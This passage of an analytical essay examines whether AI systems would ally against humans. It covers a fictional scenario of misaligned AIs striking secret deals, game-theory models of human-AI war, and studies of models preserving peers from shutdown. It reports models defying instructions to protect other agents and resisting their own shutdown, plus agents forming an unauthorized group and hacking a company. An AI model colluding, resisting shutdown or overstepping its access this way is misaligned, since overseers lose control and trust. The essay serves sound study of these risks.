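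In the scenario, most countries welcome the treaty because it stops the race and reduces the danger of war. Only the most senior American officials know about the division of space. The AIs design another Consensus-1 to enforce both the public treaty and the secret deal, but factories need nearly a year to make enough chips for it. In the meantime inspectors shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips.

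AI Futures Project's commentary explains why the AIs couldn't keep relying on mutual dependence, as Agent-4 and Deep-2 had. Elara-3 might soon become powerful enough to defeat the other two or, less likely, they might acquire a decisive weapon. Any of the three would then want to break the deal. Veld compares Consensus-1 to a government. People who fear their neighbors accept a ruler stronger than any of them, as long as they can trust the ruler.

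Veld says that the AIs are right to trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, but that many world leaders trust it by mistake. The leaders think the treaty covers much less than it does, they can't get reliable promises from the AIs, and their main alternative is war. Even the AIs are only fairly sure that they have built the deal into Consensus-1's goals, whereas *AI 2027* claims that such a design will be easy. This uncertainty makes the deal riskier for everyone. If Consensus-1 turned out to have other goals, all three AIs would already have given it control of the world.

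The deal holds in the scenario. Humans and AIs both go into space, and the United States leads a world government after the fall of China's rulers, who learn too late that Deep-2 and Agent-4 had betrayed them. Veld also found it plausible that the deal would collapse and a world war would follow. Veld thought it hard to predict which was more likely, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to work out.

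Veld admitted taking the idea from *AI 2027*, so the return of Consensus-1 shouldn't be treated as independent support for it. Veld had first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. Veld was surprised that the final ending came out so much like the slowdown ending after such a different middle, and didn't know whether the similarity reflected something real or a lack of imagination.

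### Who is at the table

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Veld's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned AIs in the deal** | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | DeepCent-2 | Agent-4 and Deep-2 |
| **Aligned AI in the deal** | None | Safer-4 | Elara-3 |
| **Humans who know the real terms** | None | The White House | The top of the US government |
| **How they divide the future** | A compromise between the AIs, with no shares given | Most of space to Safer-4's side | A quarter of space to Elara-3's side |
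| **What happens to people** | Almost all die | They live under an American-led world government | They live under an American-led world government but lose three-quarters of space |

AIs from rival countries cooperate in every column, but they join forces against all of humanity only where none of them cares about people. An AI that does care changes the result even if it is outnumbered, as Elara-3 is, but it has to be powerful. Elara-3 gets a deal because it could probably win a war, and a friendly AI without computers or weapons to back it would have had nothing to bargain with.

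The aligned AIs represent the United States and its allies, so being human does not guarantee their protection. Chinese citizens survive because the American side wants them to, and their own government has no say. Many people outside China would be in much the same position, since a country without a trustworthy AI of its own would depend on someone else's AI to value its people.

Besides their endings, the three stories share authors or advisers, nearly the same starting events and the same method of enforcement. They help identify which assumptions a deal between AIs would need, but they can't show how likely those assumptions are, and their agreement is weak evidence that real AIs would behave this way.

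### Later revisions

In his remarks on Veld's scenario, Kokotajlo admitted that he had not carefully considered what two misaligned AIs would do in a situation like Agent-4 and Deep-1's. He also called it a flaw in the slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down, and thought it would more realistically find a way to resist. This weakens the more hopeful of his own endings, in which Safer-4 has only one misaligned AI to bargain with.

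He found Veld's sequence of upheaval followed by a grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar things often happened in the group's tabletop exercises. He could also imagine the United States continuing the race and winning, or a third world war.

The authors have changed their minds more often about dates. In November 2025 they added a note to the *AI 2027* website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story, and later raised the figure to about 75%. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecast dates had moved slightly earlier.

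The largest change came on November 10, 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. On those figures, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All the forecasters now expected an AI better at AI research than the best human teams to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress substantially. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given even odds that this would happen before 2029.

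The new dates don't by themselves make a deal between AIs any more or less likely. Veld expected many of the same events if the story took place in 2030 or 2035, and thought the speed at which AIs went from matching people to far surpassing them mattered more. A fast change would leave governments little time to develop inspections that could support a treaty of their own, and would leave the AIs little time to learn how to build a successor they could trust.

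## 2024–2026: The claim in academic work, company documents and tests on current models

The AIs in Veld's scenario have to negotiate before they can act together. A formal model of conflict between humans and AI can leave out this negotiation by treating all the AIs as one player. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein use such a model to argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue.

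Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, consider AIs with roughly human abilities whose goals differ from their owners'. Under current law, such an AI is property. Its owner would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the owner, so the AI would have reason to disable humans in general. In their account, humans and AIs can each attack, by trying to disable the other side permanently, or ignore the other side and pursue their own goals.

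| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AIs 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AIs 3,000 |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000. Each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. The model is a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. It has only one AI player, so it can't represent a dilemma among AIs about whether to trust each other.

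### Whether the AIs are one player

Salib and Goldstein point out that classic studies of war treat whole nations as single players, and add in a footnote that for AIs this "may not be a simplification at all". Millions of copies of the first AGI might have identical goals, and if they could also coordinate, they would in effect make decisions as one. Once the first AGI exists, other AGIs might also attract little investment.

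The point about copies covers only the easiest case and assumes coordination without explaining it. The point about investment is a prediction, and so far success has attracted competitors. Six companies made the eight models in the shutdown experiments described below. Salib and Goldstein also describe a case their model leaves out. If two groups of people in conflict each aligned an AI to their own narrow interests, the AIs would be in conflict too.

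The model also treats humans as a single player, but the article gives a reason for doing so. Because of the law, millions of strangers know who owns what and whom the police will help, so they end up on the same side without having to plan it. AIs with no legal rights or duties would have no such guide to each other's behavior.

Suppose instead that two equal AIs split the AI side's payoff, and that an attack by only one of them fails. While humans are peaceful, each AI gets 1,500 by staying peaceful, 2,500 by joining a successful attack and 0 by attacking alone. Attacking is now the better choice for an AI only if it estimates a more than 60% chance that the other will join.

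But if humans are trying to shut both AIs down anyway, neither gains anything by staying peaceful, and even a small chance of the other's help makes attacking worthwhile. Treating every AI as an enemy could therefore create the alliance that the model assumes.

Salib and Goldstein propose contracts as a solution to the dilemma. A promise not to destroy the other side would be useless, since the victims could not sue, but billions of small trades could make peace more profitable than victory. For example, AIs might supply a cure for a disease in return for computing power. In the two-AI version, if trade raised each AI's peacetime income from 1,500 to 2,000, an AI would need to be 80% sure that its partner would join before attacking. If its peacetime income rose above 2,500, it would refuse to join even an attack that was sure to succeed.

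However, the same rights would also let AIs trade with each other. An AI that earned most of its income from other AIs would lose less by attacking humans.

### Bargaining over war and peace

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from a puzzle about wars in general. War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting. Suppose humans and AIs are dividing 100 units, the AIs have a 40% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10 units. War is then worth 30 to the AIs and 50 to humans, so both sides would do better with any deal that gives the AIs between 30 and 50.

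Goldstein gives three reasons why such a deal might fail:

- The two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AIs think their chance is 70%, they will want at least 60, and humans who still think it is 40% will offer no more than 50.
- Power may shift. If the AIs' chance will rise to 80% next year, they will then demand at least 70. Humans would do better to fight now for 50 than to wait for 30.
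- The sides may lack focal points, another name for Schelling points, that would help them limit the fighting. Human enemies can agree to spare cities and civilians, but AIs might have neither.

Goldstein also asks how AIs without a government could coordinate well enough to threaten humanity. One answer is that they might build a government in stages, starting with labor strikes at companies that employ AI workers. They could then pool money for research that benefits them all, take votes, and eventually fund a police force and collect taxes. Another answer is that they might not need a government, since most wars today are civil wars and loosely organized guerrillas can do great damage. Goldstein concludes that the analysis applies equally to one superintelligence, a swarm of copies or a union of different AIs, because the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the agents.

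This answer is fuller than the footnote in the joint article, but the number of players is part of a game's structure. The same causes of war could divide the AIs. AIs from rival companies might misjudge each other's strength, and one that expected a competitor's next model to overtake it would have reason to act first or to warn humans. The argument about focal points does support an alliance among AIs, which would probably agree on limits more easily with each other than with people. But humans would notice many of the steps toward an AI government, since a strike is hard to keep secret.

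Disunity among AIs might make humans safer from a coordinated attack, but it could also make peace harder. If the AIs had no government, nobody could sign a treaty on behalf of all of them or stop one from breaking it.

### How companies and expert reports describe the danger

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compares powerful AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine 50 million brilliant minds and consider what the country intends, as if it had a single purpose. But he also takes up the objection that different AIs could keep each other in check, as humans do.

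Amodei's answer relies on correlated failure. Humans vary enormously, but AI companies use similar training methods, which might fail in the same way at the same time. Because training is so expensive, all AIs might even derive from a very small number of base models, the general-purpose networks that companies adapt for particular uses. He says other companies have adopted parts of Anthropic's approach of training Claude to follow a written constitution of values and principles.

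The argument is a good reason not to rely on one AI to check another, since both may have the same flaw, but it does not show that flawed AIs would help each other. Amodei adds that they might not need to, because if attack is easier than defense, even a small number of misaligned AIs could do great harm while most AIs remained good.

Amodei also disagrees with Yudkowsky's 2001 view that complicated human instincts would not appear in AI by accident. He thinks models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from the writing they learn from, including science fiction about AIs rebelling, which he fears could shape how models expect to behave. If he is right, stories like *Colossus* might make the alliances they describe slightly more likely. But he rejects the view that theory alone shows that rebellion is inevitable or even probable.

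A February 2026 report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 has a section headed "Limited opportunity for collusion". The report assesses the danger, among others, that the model might help future misaligned models. A company can limit its own models' opportunities to collude because it decides what they can send to each other, but it has much less control over a competitor's models.

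Expert reports define the danger more broadly, in ways that don't require AI systems to conspire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that one AI or many could cause a loss of control, by accident or on purpose. It could also happen gradually, as AIs gained economic, cultural and political influence.

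The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. This is a reason for caution about experiments that test a model's behavior toward another AI in an invented situation.

### Models that protect other models

In a 2026 paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether a model would protect another AI from shutdown. They gave the model an ordinary task, such as evaluating another AI agent's work, and let it see a record of how well the two had worked together. Doing the task as instructed would lead to the other agent's shutdown, and nobody asked the model to prevent this.

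The eight models were OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Potter and colleagues found that all of them violated instructions in ways that protected the other agent. The highest rate was 99%, which was not typical. The models protected cooperative partners more, but they also protected some that they recognized as uncooperative. They also resisted their own shutdown more when another agent was present.

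The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human behavior or have a general aversion to harming other agents. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported another possibility, "something resembling AI solidarity". The experimental setup could also affect the behavior, since a record that rates a colleague 9.5 out of 10 for trust may prompt a model to act out the role of a loyal friend.

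A later replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested the solidarity explanation by replacing the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models tested protected humans and AIs to a similar extent. This is strong evidence that the original result didn't come from a special loyalty to AIs. It doesn't show which one a model would protect if it had to choose between them.

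The replication also reran the original experiments on five models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most situations, but not its size. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results from its published ones when it reran Gemini 3 Flash.

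Greater ability did not consistently make models more protective. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models tended to protect their colleagues less, though the decline was uneven. More reasoning time made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. In 99% of the runs where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning identified a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification, so simple confusion does not explain its behavior.

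*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* relied partly on another AI to score the results and did not investigate what caused the behavior. Its results still matter for people who want AIs to monitor each other, because a monitor that protects other AIs is unreliable even if it would do the same for a human. Some Claude models instead refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical. An open refusal can still interfere with oversight, but people can see it and give the job to someone else.

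None of the models in these tests needed a promise of anything in return, so the experiments bear on the loyalty version of the claim, not the bargain version. The experiments also involved only individual models that had a history of interacting with each other. A model that protects a familiar partner might not protect an unfamiliar model from a rival company.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* also cites an incident outside these experiments, in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had formed an unauthorized group and taken unauthorized actions to help each other. This is better evidence that AIs can organize themselves without permission than an invented office task is. But the agents all worked inside one company, and helping another agent is not the same as joining it against humans.

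### Models that prefer AI-written text

AIs could also favor each other unintentionally. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. The descriptions covered 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, all much older than those in the shutdown experiments.

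The researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written what. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI-written description.

| | People, GPT-4's text | Models, GPT-4's text | People, GPT-3.5's text | Models, GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Products** | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| **Papers** | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| **Films** | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

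The models chose AI-written text more often than people did in every case except film descriptions written by GPT-3.5. The gap was by far the largest for products. Laurito and colleagues call the human comparison preliminary because only 13 people took part, with six judging each kind of text. Some models tended to pick whichever description came first. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to reduce this problem, but the tendency could still have hidden part of the preference for AI-written text.

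Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues did not establish what caused the preference. After a published criticism, they accepted in *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) that the models might be reacting to an AI style of writing and not to the writer's identity. That style might lead a model to rate the product more highly, which would still put human writers at a disadvantage.

If loyalty to their own kind of AI had caused the preference, models might have favored their own writing most. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by comparing how often each model chose its own descriptions and how often it chose other models' descriptions. For products, the models chose AI-written text 78.8% of the time when it was their own and 77.5% when it was another model's. The figures were 60.5% and 61.5% for papers, and 67.4% and 62.0% for films.

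Across all three, Żatuchin estimated an advantage of 1.9 percentage points for a model's own writing, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment would very probably have detected an advantage of five points, but could have missed an advantage of two or three. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company, showed no sign of favoring each other's text.

An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues had found an advantage of nearly 15 points. But Żatuchin notes that in that experiment a model's own text also repeated the answer the model would already have given, and this agreement may explain the advantage.

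A preference shared by models from rival companies is closer to correlated failure than to loyalty. It is also a mild example of what Amodei fears, since one company's AI might be a poor check on another's if both favor the same things.

The preference could also affect trade. Laurito and colleagues describe a speculative future in which AI agents do business on their own account and gradually come to deal mainly with each other because they prefer one another's offers. Hanson hoped that trade would give AIs and humans so many ties that an attack on humans would hurt AIs too. If AIs consistently chose other AIs as partners, those ties could weaken even if no AI had decided to exclude people.
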